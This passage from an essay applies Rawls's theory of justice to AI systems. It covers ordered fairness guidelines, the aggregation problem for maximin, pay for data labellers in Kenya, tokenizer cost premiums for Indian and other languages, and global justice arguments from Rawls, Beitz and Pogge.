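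Westerstrand includes companies that provide influential technology in the basic structure. She points out that Rawls included the family, although families can't make laws, which is a good argument against defining the basic structure by legal power. She also argues that regulation hasn't been enough, because companies lobbied heavily over the European Union's AI Act and regulators often understand the effects of complicated systems only after their release. But weak regulation might call for stronger regulation instead. Westerstrand argues that companies have little to lose by taking on more responsibility, citing a 2024 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which 89 per cent of senior executives agreed that their ethical frameworks support innovation. These answers are not the best evidence, because the executives were describing their own firms.

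She also concedes that nobody has a measure of how profound an effect must be. This is a real difficulty, but it hardly matters for a public chatbot, because the employment service has to act justly on either account, even if it buys its software from a company.

The accounts do differ when no law forbids a harmful practice, such as an employer using software that rejects capable people because of their dialect. The employer is already acting unjustly on the profound effects account. On the coercive account, the legislature has failed to provide fair opportunity, though the employer may still have wronged the applicants in some other way. The distinction determines whether the employer or the legislature has to act first.

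Google Books is an intermediate case. Gabriel thinks systems for searching and selecting information probably have profound effects, because they influence what people believe. He is less sure that background justice depends on them, and calls the case for extending the principles to them somewhat inconclusive. Readers can also still go to a library, although they would lose that option if libraries threw out their printed books because Google had scanned them.

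Some requirements of justice still apply to products outside the basic structure. According to Gabriel, Rawls left the media out of that structure but still expected them to give citizens a fair chance to take part in politics. On this view, Google need not arrange its search results to help the poorest readers, but it should not hide books that criticise the government. Gabriel adds that citizens may deserve a say in any technology with a large enough impact. Critics might worry that this would stifle private experiments, but he answers that people's freedom also depends on controlling what others can impose on them.

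### Applying the principles in order

Of all Gabriel's demands, engineers have mostly taken up the last. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) warns that an algorithm can satisfy one standard of fairness without being just, since Rawls's other principles may also apply to it. Westerstrand's 2024 guidelines for AI keep the whole list and its order. In brief, they require that:

1. AI must not threaten anyone's basic liberties.
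2. AI must not damage people's opportunities to seek income and wealth. Where it helps to distribute jobs or education, developers must correct for bias in the data and the algorithm, and the system must explain its results.
3. Any inequality that AI affects must satisfy the difference principle.

An invented choice between four arrangements for the employment service shows how much the order matters:

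| Arrangement | Problem | Average income of the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that reads claimants' private messages to detect fraud | Violates a basic liberty | 14,000 |
| Chatbot that refers dialect speakers to worse jobs | Violates fair opportunity | 13,000 |
| Chatbot that judges everyone by the same fair standard | None | 12,000 |
| No chatbot | None | 11,000 |

Anyone who applies only the difference principle will choose the chatbot that reads private messages. Applying the guidelines in order rules out both that chatbot and the one that disadvantages dialect speakers, and selects the one with the fair standard. The poorest fifth then have 2,000 less than they could have had. Someone living on 12,000 might reasonably think this is a lot to pay for other people's privacy, or even their own. Rawls allowed limits on liberty where social conditions make full liberty impossible,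 but only as far as the limits help bring about a time when they are no longer needed. Saving money on fraud investigations would not meet that condition.

The order does not settle conflicts within the first guideline. Westerstrand gives the example of mass surveillance, which might protect people's physical integrity by preventing some assaults, while threatening their freedom of thought. Both are basic liberties, so the order does not rank one above the other.

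Under the second guideline, an employer should not use AI in hiring if developers can't meet the guideline's conditions, however much time it would save. Westerstrand thinks present data make these conditions nearly impossible to meet. Human recruiters are biased too, and she argues that they should meet the same standard, but also that software makes bias systematic.

This doesn't help an employer who has to choose between two imperfect methods. Suppose recruiters shortlist 40 per cent of capable applicants in general but only 20 per cent of those who write in a dialect, while the software shortlists 40 and 30 per cent. Banning the software would uphold the principle but harm capable applicants who write in a dialect. A Rawlsian could allow it as a step towards fair opportunity, provided the employer kept working on the remaining gap and other employers didn't all buy the same software.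 If they did, an applicant it misjudged would be rejected everywhere.

The third guideline is even harder to apply to a single company. In Westerstrand's example, a bank uses AI to predict which borrowers will default. The system respects the basic liberties and has no uncorrected bias, but it fails the difference principle because its benefits go mainly to shareholders. However, if the government taxed those profits and spent the money on the poor, the least advantaged could benefit after all, so we can't judge the system by looking at the bank alone.

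### Why fair decisions may not add up

The bank illustrates a problem that affects almost every use of maximin described so far. Franke (2024) argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that many proposals apply the difference principle to each automated decision and assume, without saying so, that society as a whole will then satisfy it.

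A small example shows why the assumption is false. Two systems each affect Ana and Ben, and each has an option A and an option B. Option A gives both people 4 in either system. Option B gives Ana 3 and Ben 10 in the first system, and Ana 10 and Ben 3 in the second. Maximin chooses A in both systems, because 4 is more than 3. The totals are:

| Choice | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A in both systems | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
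| B in the first, A in the second | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| A in the first, B in the second | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| B in both systems | 3 + 10 = 13 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

Both people would be much better off with B in both systems, so two decisions that each follow maximin lead to a result that maximin rejects. Neither developer can fix this alone, because switching only one system to B lowers the worst total from 8 to 7. They would have to coordinate, or someone with authority over both would have to choose for them. Rules of strict equality avoid this particular problem, because if every system gives everyone the same amount, the totals are also the same, though they may be low.

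The difference can become larger with more systems. Suppose there are ten, and under option B each system independently gives each person either 3 or 10 with equal probability. Everyone gets a total of 40 under A. Under B the average total is 65, the worst-off fifth averages about 50, and only about one person in a hundred gets less than 40. A strict maximin rule still favours A, since in a large population somebody will get 3 from every system and end up with 30. Rawls's principle, which is based on the prospects of a broad group, would favour B.

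But the losses even out only if they fall on different people, as with repeated decisions about a single product. If Ana gets 3 from all ten systems, she ends up with 30 instead of 40. Language technologies seem closer to this case, since a person whose dialect a benefits chatbot misinterprets will probably also have trouble with an employer's interview software and a hospital's phone line. Franke's argument shows that applying maximin to each system doesn't guarantee justice overall, though it may still be a sensible precaution where the same people keep losing.

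*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) observes that a series of decisions that are each just by local standards may still cause serious problems for one group. Rawls made a similar point about markets, where fair conditions can wear away "even though no one acts unfairly". On liberty, Westerstrand cites the lawyer Jamie Susskind, who similarly warns that many technologies might together create an oppressive atmosphere even if each seems reasonable on its own.

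*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published reply to Franke, agrees that applying the difference principle locally isn't enough to secure fairness across society. Someone also has to examine the combined effects of different systems. A government could test its benefits, health and employment systems on the same sample of people and count how many people each system fails and how many all three fail. For language technologies, this would probably be more informative than another score for the group that a single product serves worst.

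### The objection from ideal theory

A government that added up every benefit and harm would still need to know what to look for. The philosopher Charles Mills argued in 2005 that ideal theory is a bad guide. It begins with a society that has no history of oppression, so racism appears only as a departure from the model, to be dealt with later. Mills thought this omission was convenient for people who had benefited from racism.

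Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton applied the objection to machine learning in 2020. They regard most technical work on fairness as small-scale ideal theory. Researchers pick a feature that a fair world would have, such as equal error rates, and treat any deviation from it as the injustice to remove. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that this approach can hide some injustices, lead to poor advice about remedies and leave it unclear who should act.

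For example, a test of the Danish speech recogniser would show the same errors whether the company had chosen not to record older people or older people had refused to take part. The company should change its recruitment in the first case and find out why people don't trust it in the second. Maximin doesn't aim at equal error rates, but it also starts from the scores, so it can't distinguish the two cases either.

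Silva (2025) concludes in *Justice and AI Fairness* that Rawls is the wrong philosopher for cases of racist or sexist AI. The difference principle concerns income groups rather than races or sexes. Silva also finds no help in Rawls's non-ideal theory, as the philosopher A. John Simmons reads it. On this reading, the theory's purpose is to move a society towards the ideal by steps that are morally permissible, politically feasible and likely to work. It requires removing a particular injustice only if doing so serves that purpose, and Silva thinks that even a new form of discrimination could be permissible if it were a necessary stage on the way.

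That last claim is hard to reconcile with the condition that each step be morally permissible. Silva also says that Rawls's theory wouldn't condemn a racist AI decision in itself. This is true of the difference principle, but Rawls's other requirements address such wrongs. A public chatbot that treats claimants differently by race violates the rule of law on Shelby's reading of Rawls, and one that screens applicants this way violates fair equality of opportunity.

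A better point in Silva's favour is that Rawls's theory gives little help in noticing such wrongs. In 1968, the American schoolteacher Jane Elliott taught her class about racism by giving blue-eyed children privileges over brown-eyed ones. Silva imagines the exercise continuing for weeks, with the brown-eyed children at the back. The teacher gets used to not looking there and doesn't notice a clever girl with her hand up, though no rule tells the teacher to ignore her.

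Silva prefers the theory of Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher who studied how habits and unspoken rules like these keep some groups powerless. Young valued meetings where people compare experiences and find words for them. A claimant whom a chatbot keeps misunderstanding may blame their own typing, but if twenty claimants compare transcripts, they may discover that the chatbot fails on the same dialect words every time, and can then tell the developers.

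### Structural injustice instead of bias and harm

Researchers on language technology have made little use of such methods. In *Moving beyond harm. A critical review of how NLP research approaches discrimination*, Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025) found 207 papers on discrimination by language systems among those published in 2022 by the field's main association, and read a random sample of 50. Only 22 offered an explanation of why the behaviour was wrong, and only 25 cited any non-technical work on the subject. The main contribution of all but one was a technical remedy or a way to measure bias. The sample is from before the spread of chatbots, but the results resemble earlier findings by Blodgett and colleagues.

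Schulz and colleagues think the vocabulary is partly to blame. "Bias" need not refer to anything wrong. "Harm" is closer, but a falling coconut can harm someone without wronging them, and people can suffer an injustice without obvious harm. Their example is Kenyan workers who earned about two dollars an hour removing toxic material from ChatGPT's output. Even if the pay was good by local standards and the work left no psychological damage, they consider the arrangement unjust because it grew out of colonial exploitation. Some will disagree about that case, but it shows that a study of a chatbot's answers can miss the workers who made those answers acceptable.

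They propose starting instead from structural injustice, using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's sense of the term. A structure is a network of social positions and relations. It is unjust if the practices behind it distort people's understanding of what is valuable, or organise people in wrongful ways, for example by distributing resources unjustly.

This changes how we should judge some technical improvements. Schulz and colleagues point out that face recognition may become more dangerous to a minority as it becomes more accurate, if the police use it to control that minority. The same could be true of speech recognition. For example, a recogniser might improve most for the dialect it had served worst, and a prison might then use it to monitor phone calls. The improvement counts as progress under maximin over accuracy, but it may harm the people whose calls the prison can now search.

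Schulz and colleagues still take from Rawls the democratic baseline of equal rights and equal opportunities that they use to judge technology. They mainly criticize research limited to a system's output, and Gabriel, who starts from institutions, could accept most of that criticism.

### Why a Rawlsian still wants an ideal

Rawls's order of priority shows which injustices to deal with first. Suppose that the employment service can fix only one fault in its chatbot this year. The chatbot stores private conversations for the police, refers dialect speakers to worse jobs, and gives slow answers to people with old phones. Under Rawls's order, the service should stop storing the conversations, because liberty comes first. He thought that ideal theory was useful for this reason, since the priority of liberty "points out the most urgent changes" even in a society that can't yet secure every liberty.

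An ideal also helps measure injustice. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that researchers should look at how far people are from the distribution they ought to have, and who is furthest from it. If one group is entitled to 100 a week and another to 60, a faulty system that pays both 60 looks equal, and only someone who knows the entitlements can see that the first group is losing 40.

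Amartya Sen disagrees that comparisons require an ideal. He argues that we can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing that Everest is the highest of all. This seems right for easy cases. We don't need a theory of a perfect society to see that a chatbot that understands all claimants is better than one that understands half of them. Simmons answers that reformers are also planning a route, and climbing the nearer hill may take them further from the highest one. For example, the employment service might close its local offices because it has a better chatbot, which would make it harder to provide the human help that some claimants will always need.

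The reply justifies having an ideal, but it doesn't show that Rawls's ideal is complete. His order of priority can rank only faults that someone has reported. The employment service would learn about the stored conversations from its own records, but it might never learn about the referrals unless dialect speakers compared the jobs they were offered.

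## Costs and gains across national borders

The people who prepare a chatbot's training data, the company that owns it and the people who use it are often in different countries. Workers in Kenya labelled samples of toxic text that the American company OpenAI used to train a filter, and a shop in India may now use one of OpenAI's models to answer its customers. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned that the benefits of such models would probably not reach everyone equally, because access depends on language, hardware, internet connection and skill. They thought that justice applies to how benefits and risks are spread across the world. Rawls's theory is hard to apply to this question because he meant the difference principle to hold within a single society.

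### Pay and conditions of data workers

Before anyone can use a chatbot, workers label text, compare answers and read disturbing material so that software can learn to block it. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues left these workers' conditions out of their report, which covered only the risks of operating a model. Technology companies outsource much of this work to poorer countries. Sama, a San Francisco firm with a large office in Nairobi, has done such work for Meta and OpenAI and has faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and psychological trauma.

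WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, carried out with the Data Labelers Association, a workers' organisation. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 Kenyan shillings from their main platform or employer, and men earned 26,107 (about $200). Both averages are above the national minimum wage, which rose from 16,114 to 18,047 shillings in May 2026, according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage Increased in Kenya from 01 May 2026* (2026). But only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to live on after paying for the internet access, power and insurance that self-employed workers must buy for themselves. Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

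The sample is small, and the workers volunteered just after Meta ended its contract with Sama. More than 1,000 people lost their jobs as a result, so it is unsurprising that nine in ten respondents were worried about their future. Some respondents label photos and video rather than text.

The work can cause lasting damage. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day labelling pornography and then worked a second job writing the messages of supposed AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care, and for an end to strict secrecy agreements. These agreements would also trouble a Rawlsian, because citizens can't judge whether an arrangement is fair if the people in it aren't allowed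 to describe it.

Higher pay might not satisfy all of these workers' demands. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kgomo and colleagues, 2025), which several African content moderators co-wrote, describes their campaign as a struggle for recognition, both as professionals and as members of society. Rawls's closest category to this kind of recognition is probably the social bases of self-respect.

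Conditions are poor elsewhere too. TIME reported on 250 platform workers in 51 countries who spent 26.8 per cent of their time on unpaid tasks, such as looking for work and taking tests. Their average pay, counting that time, was $2.15 an hour. The trade union CWA surveyed 160 American data workers and found that their median wage was $15 an hour and that a quarter relied on public assistance. Living costs explain some of the difference in pay, and the American figure may not count unpaid time.

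Employers reply that the jobs are good by local standards. The data company Scale AI told AFP that it pays at least the minimum wage wherever it operates and offers mental health support. An Indian employer told the news site Context that 15,000 to 25,000 rupees a month ($183 to $305) is a very good salary in a village with few other jobs for women.

If that is true, the workers are better off than they would be without the job. This would meet the lower of the two standards that Gabriel draws from the difference principle. The higher standard requires that no other feasible arrangement would do more for them. It seems likely that one would, such as the same job with paid waiting time and proper counselling, given how much money AI companies now have. But a Kenyan worker can demand the higher standard from an American company only if the difference principle applies across borders.

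### Why some languages cost more

Companies that sell access to their models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that can be a whole word, part of a word or part of a character. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. To build the most common kind of tokenizer, a developer starts with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, as its first tokens. The developer then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full.

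Most of these collections are largely English, so common English words become single tokens while words in many other languages stay split into several. The script also affects the number of tokens. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, but a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, takes three, so the tokenizer has to use some of its merges just to reassemble the character. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained tokenizers on the same content in different scripts and still found that some scripts needed more tokens. More training text in a language therefore won't necessarily remove the difference.

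Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, work out what this means for an imaginary customer service chatbot that handles 100,000 chats a month. In English, each chat uses 800 tokens of input and 400 of output. OpenAI's GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the monthly bill is

100,000 × (800 × $2.50 + 400 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $600

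This was about 56,640 rupees in November 2026. To estimate the bill in another language, they multiply this by the number of tokens that language needs per English token for the same content. Marathi needs 1.82, which brings the bill to about 102,800 rupees. Odia, a language of eastern India, needs 5.01, which brings it to about 283,600. These estimates assume that the chatbot replies in the customer's language. If every request also included a long set of instructions in English, the relative difference would be smaller.

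The business pays this bill and its customers may never see it, but the business might raise its prices or offer the chatbot only in English. People who use a free chatbot don't pay by the token either, but they may reach a usage limit sooner.

The differences were larger in 2023, when Ahia and colleagues found that Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as English with ChatGPT. That may have been an underestimate, because Arimbur and colleagues count 8.3 times as many for Telugu with a tokenizer from the same generation of models. ChatGPT could also process only 4,096 tokens at once. In a test of summarising news articles, most Telugu and Amharic items left no room for a worked example, although examples usually improved the results in other languages. Speakers of the languages that cost more and worked less well also tended to live where people could least afford the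 service.

### What newer tokenizers have changed

Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies, and the extra cost has fallen sharply for most Indian languages. The table shows how many tokens Arimbur and colleagues found each language needs for every English token. OpenAI used GPT-4o's tokenizer for the GPT-5 models too. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-105B |
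|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Across the 25 combinations of language and script tested, the median ratio fell from 4.98 with GPT-4 to 1.82 with GPT-4o. Santali, in its own script, was the only one whose ratio rose. It was already the worst served, so strict maximin over languages would choose GPT-4's tokenizer over GPT-4o's, even though the other 24 combinations would all be worse off. This is a clear case against applying maximin to a list of languages. It does not excuse neglecting Santali, because Sarvam's tokenizer brings its ratio down to 1.81 and needs only about 1 per cent more tokens than GPT-4o's for English. However, Sarvam's vocabulary is larger, and these tests do not show how well it handles languages from outside India or how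 good the model's answers are.

Price per token can matter more than the number of tokens. At list prices, Sarvam's model would run the imaginary chatbot in Odia for about 5,100 rupees a month, less than a tenth of what GPT-4o costs in English. A business that is happy with the quality of Sarvam's answers can therefore avoid most of the problem.

People can also avoid some of the cost by switching scripts. Telugu in Latin letters needed only a quarter as many tokens as Telugu in its own script with GPT-4's tokenizer, but just 10 per cent fewer with GPT-4o's. The smaller difference is an improvement even for people who would have switched, since they no longer have to give up their script to get a reasonable price.

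Results for other parts of the world are similar. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared tokenizers from seven model families widely used in 2026. Depending on the tokenizer, the median language needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English. Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, needed 2.43 times as many with Google's Gemma 3 and 14.32 times as many with a tokenizer from the French company Mistral. French needed 1.31 to 1.58 times as many, and Wolof, a West African language, 1.62 to 1.79. A high token count is therefore a poor guide to who is disadvantaged, since French speakers in Paris also pay more than English speakers.

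A moderate premium can grow in a long conversation, because the software often resends the whole history with each new message. Google charged $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $4 once a request exceeded 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated a conversation that grew by the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens per turn. The French version, with a premium of 1.41, reached the higher price at turn 29, and the English version reached it at turn 41. From turn 29 to turn 40, each French turn cost 1.41 × 2, or about 2.8 times as much as the English one.

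Context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, are also measured in tokens. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short programming lessons. With GPT-4o, a window of 128,000 tokens held only as much content in Bengali as about 82,000 tokens would in English, and only as much in Yoruba as about 54,000 would. The Yoruba figure is less certain because the researchers relied on machine translation, checked only for obvious errors. Bengali needed 4.5 times as many tokens as English with two older models that anyone can download. A school that used one of these models in Bengali, to save money or because its internet connection is poor, would therefore lose much more of the window than it would with GPT-4o.

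Developers may be able to fix this without training a new model. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added tokens to an existing model so that characters it had split into several tokens each became a single token. In tests on 12 languages, the model's internal representation of a text often stayed similar after the change. That is promising, but similar representations don't guarantee equally good answers.

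### Who uses chatbots

Chatbot use has spread quickly, including in poorer countries. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, and that use was growing faster in lower-income countries. But use still differed greatly between countries. In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic compared each country's share of the use of its chatbot Claude with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of population, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times, so use per working-age person was about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. Claude is only one product, and programmers use it heavily, so the differences for chatbots in general may be smaller.

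National averages also hide who is left out within a country. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) reported that half of India's population had no internet access. Most of these people were women, rural residents and Adivasis (members of India's indigenous communities). Chatbots that speak could be especially useful to people who can't read, as Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues pointed out, but only if they have a device and a connection.

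None of these figures measures how much anyone gains. A farmer who asks one question about a crop disease may benefit more than an office worker who has a chatbot rewrite fifty emails. To apply the difference principle, researchers would need to know how chatbots affect the incomes and opportunities of the poorest people, including those who never use one.

### The duty of assistance in *The Law of Peoples*

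Rawls set out his view of international justice in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined a second original position, in which the parties represent whole peoples instead of individual citizens. They don't know how large, rich or powerful their people is. Rawls thought they would agree to respect each other's independence, keep treaties, honour human rights and limit how they fight wars, but would not agree to a global difference principle.

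They would accept a duty to assist what Rawls called burdened societies, which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to support just or decent institutions. (A decent society need not be a liberal democracy, but it respects human rights and consults its members.) The duty ends once a society can support just or decent institutions on its own, even if it is still much poorer than others.

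Rawls defended this limit with an example of two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later, the first is twice as rich. If both countries are just or decent and chose freely, Rawls saw no reason to tax the first to benefit the second. He also thought that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions, and observed that Japan had prospered with few natural resources while Argentina had struggled with many.

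The example fits a country that could have invested in language technology but chose other things. It fits speakers of Odia and Khmer less well, because they did not decide which text American and French companies would use to build tokenizers. Rawls did allow for correcting some inequalities of this kind, since he expected peoples to agree on fair terms of trade and to correct unjustified effects of the organisations through which they cooperate. A Rawlsian could argue that those terms should include rules for trade in AI services, but Rawls did not say what would make such effects unjustified.

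### Beitz and Pogge

Charles Beitz had already argued for a global difference principle in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). One of his arguments is that the difference principle applies wherever people cooperate to produce benefits and burdens, and that trade and investment have made the world economy a system of such cooperation. On this view, national borders have no special importance for deciding who owes what to whom, and the least advantaged are the poorest people in the world.

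A chatbot built with Kenyan labour and sold in India looks like a good example of such cooperation. But this argument supports the claims of the Kenyan workers better than those of a Bodo speaker in India with no internet access, who contributes little or nothing to the product. Beitz later put less weight on actual cooperation and more on the equal moral standing of persons, which would cover both the workers and the Bodo speaker.

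Thomas Pogge extends Rawls's approach to the whole world. In *Realizing Rawls* (1989), he argues that nationality is as arbitrary as race or class at birth, so an original position should represent everyone in the world. He also rejects Rawls's explanation of poverty, arguing that even if badly governed countries do worse than well-governed ones, international rules may still hold all poor countries back. Similarly, differences between pupils in one class don't prove that the teacher has no influence. In later work, Pogge argues that rich countries not only fail to help poor people but also violate a duty not to harm them, because they impose rules on trade and finance that foreseeably keep them poor.

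Defenders of Rawls reply that the difference principle applies only where there are institutions for it to regulate. The philosopher Samuel Freeman argues that it is a principle for designing property law, contract law and taxation, which depend on a political authority, and there is no world state. This is a serious objection to applying the full principle across borders, but a weaker one to Pogge's claim about harm, because governments have made international rules without a world state and could change them.

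### What each view would ask of a company

Applying the views of Rawls, Beitz and Pogge to an AI company requires inference, because they were not writing about such companies. Suppose an American company sells a chatbot that costs five times as much to run in Odia as in English.

Under *The Law of Peoples*, the company must respect human rights and obey fair laws and trade agreements, but it may charge more for Odia. The American government might owe help to a burdened society, which could include a translation tool for that society's courts or clinics. The duty would end once those institutions worked, even if chatbots still served the local languages badly. Kenya has an elected government and courts that hear workers' complaints. If that places it above Rawls's threshold, the duty of assistance gives its data workers no claim to higher pay, and they would have to rely on Kenyan law.

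Beitz's principle would apply first to international institutions. Governments might, for example, tax AI companies' profits and spend the money on the world's poorest people. If the company also applied the principle to its own prices, it could charge the same for the same content in every language. Suppose English accounts for 99 per cent of its customer service chats and Odia for 1 per cent. Using the earlier costs, the common price would be

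0.99 × 56,640 + 0.01 × 283,600 ≈ 58,900 rupees

English customers would pay 4 per cent more and Odia customers 79 per cent less. This seems a small increase for a large benefit, if the customers who benefit are poorer. But an Odia-speaking bank would also get the discount, and an English-speaking charity would help pay for it. A better tokenizer would avoid the transfer. Charging by the character is simpler but would not equalise prices, since the same content takes more characters in some languages. Serval's French texts, for instance, were 18 per cent longer than the English ones.

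Under Pogge's argument from harm, the company would owe more to the workers than to the speakers. The company helps to set the workers' pay, hours and secrecy agreements, so it shares responsibility if those terms keep them poor or make them ill. A speaker whose language the company doesn't support has a weaker complaint against the company, but may still have one against the international economic order.

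### Fairness methods and Indian institutions

Some of these inequalities lie within one country, where even Rawls would apply the difference principle. Hindi, Odia and Santali are Indian languages, and the Indian government could fund models or set rules for public services so that the poorest speakers benefit. But Indian critics doubt that methods from the United States and Europe would correctly identify these speakers.

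Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised communities in India. They found that standard fairness methods make assumptions that often don't hold there. The methods assume that each account belongs to one person, but many Indian women borrow phones from relatives, so a company that compares satisfaction by the account holder's gender may be measuring the wrong people. The methods also assume that the groups to compare are the ones familiar from American law, such as races. In India the comparison would have to include castes, the ranked groups into which people are born, and official data by caste are hard to obtain.

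Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, showed that a bias test using American names can mislead in India. They measured how strongly two language models associated male and female names with different words. With American names, MuRIL, a model trained on more Indian data, seemed less biased than the multilingual model mBERT. With Indian names, MuRIL showed more stereotypes than mBERT. They also found that a standard program for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative gave lower scores to sentences that mentioned Dalits, the people whom the caste system treats as lowest. A developer who applied maximin to groups chosen in California would miss these biases.

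A Rawlsian can accept most of this objection, which is mainly about data and categories, because fair equality of opportunity condemns caste discrimination. But Sambasivan and colleagues also question whether Rawls should be the starting point. They contrast his distributive justice with the social justice of B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. For Ambedkar, caste was a system of contempt and exclusion as well as poverty, so a fairer distribution of goods would not be enough to end it.

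India's own remedy is a system of quotas, called reservations, that sets aside places in public jobs, universities and elected bodies, originally for Dalits and Adivasis and later also for other groups. Nearly everyone Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed brought it up as a possible model for fair algorithms.

A company about to record 1,000 hours of Hindi speech would choose speakers differently under a quota than under maximin. Under maximin, it would record the group for which its speech recogniser has the highest error rate, until another group's rate was higher. With a 30 per cent quota for Dalit and Adivasi speakers, it would record 300 hours of their speech whatever the error rates. The company would not need to measure error rates for each caste, but it would have to ask people about their caste, which can expose them to discrimination. The 300 hours also might not be enough.

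Job quotas would be closer to the original purpose of reservations. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees described India's AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes, with little experience of discrimination. Reserved places on the teams that choose data and test products would give other people some power over the technology, which better accuracy can't do. Rawls counts the powers of office among the primary goods, and a Rawlsian could defend such quotas as a step towards fair opportunity in a society that doesn't yet have it. A Santali speaker on the team might also have noticed that the new tokenizer made Santali more expensive while making every other Indian language in the test cheaper.
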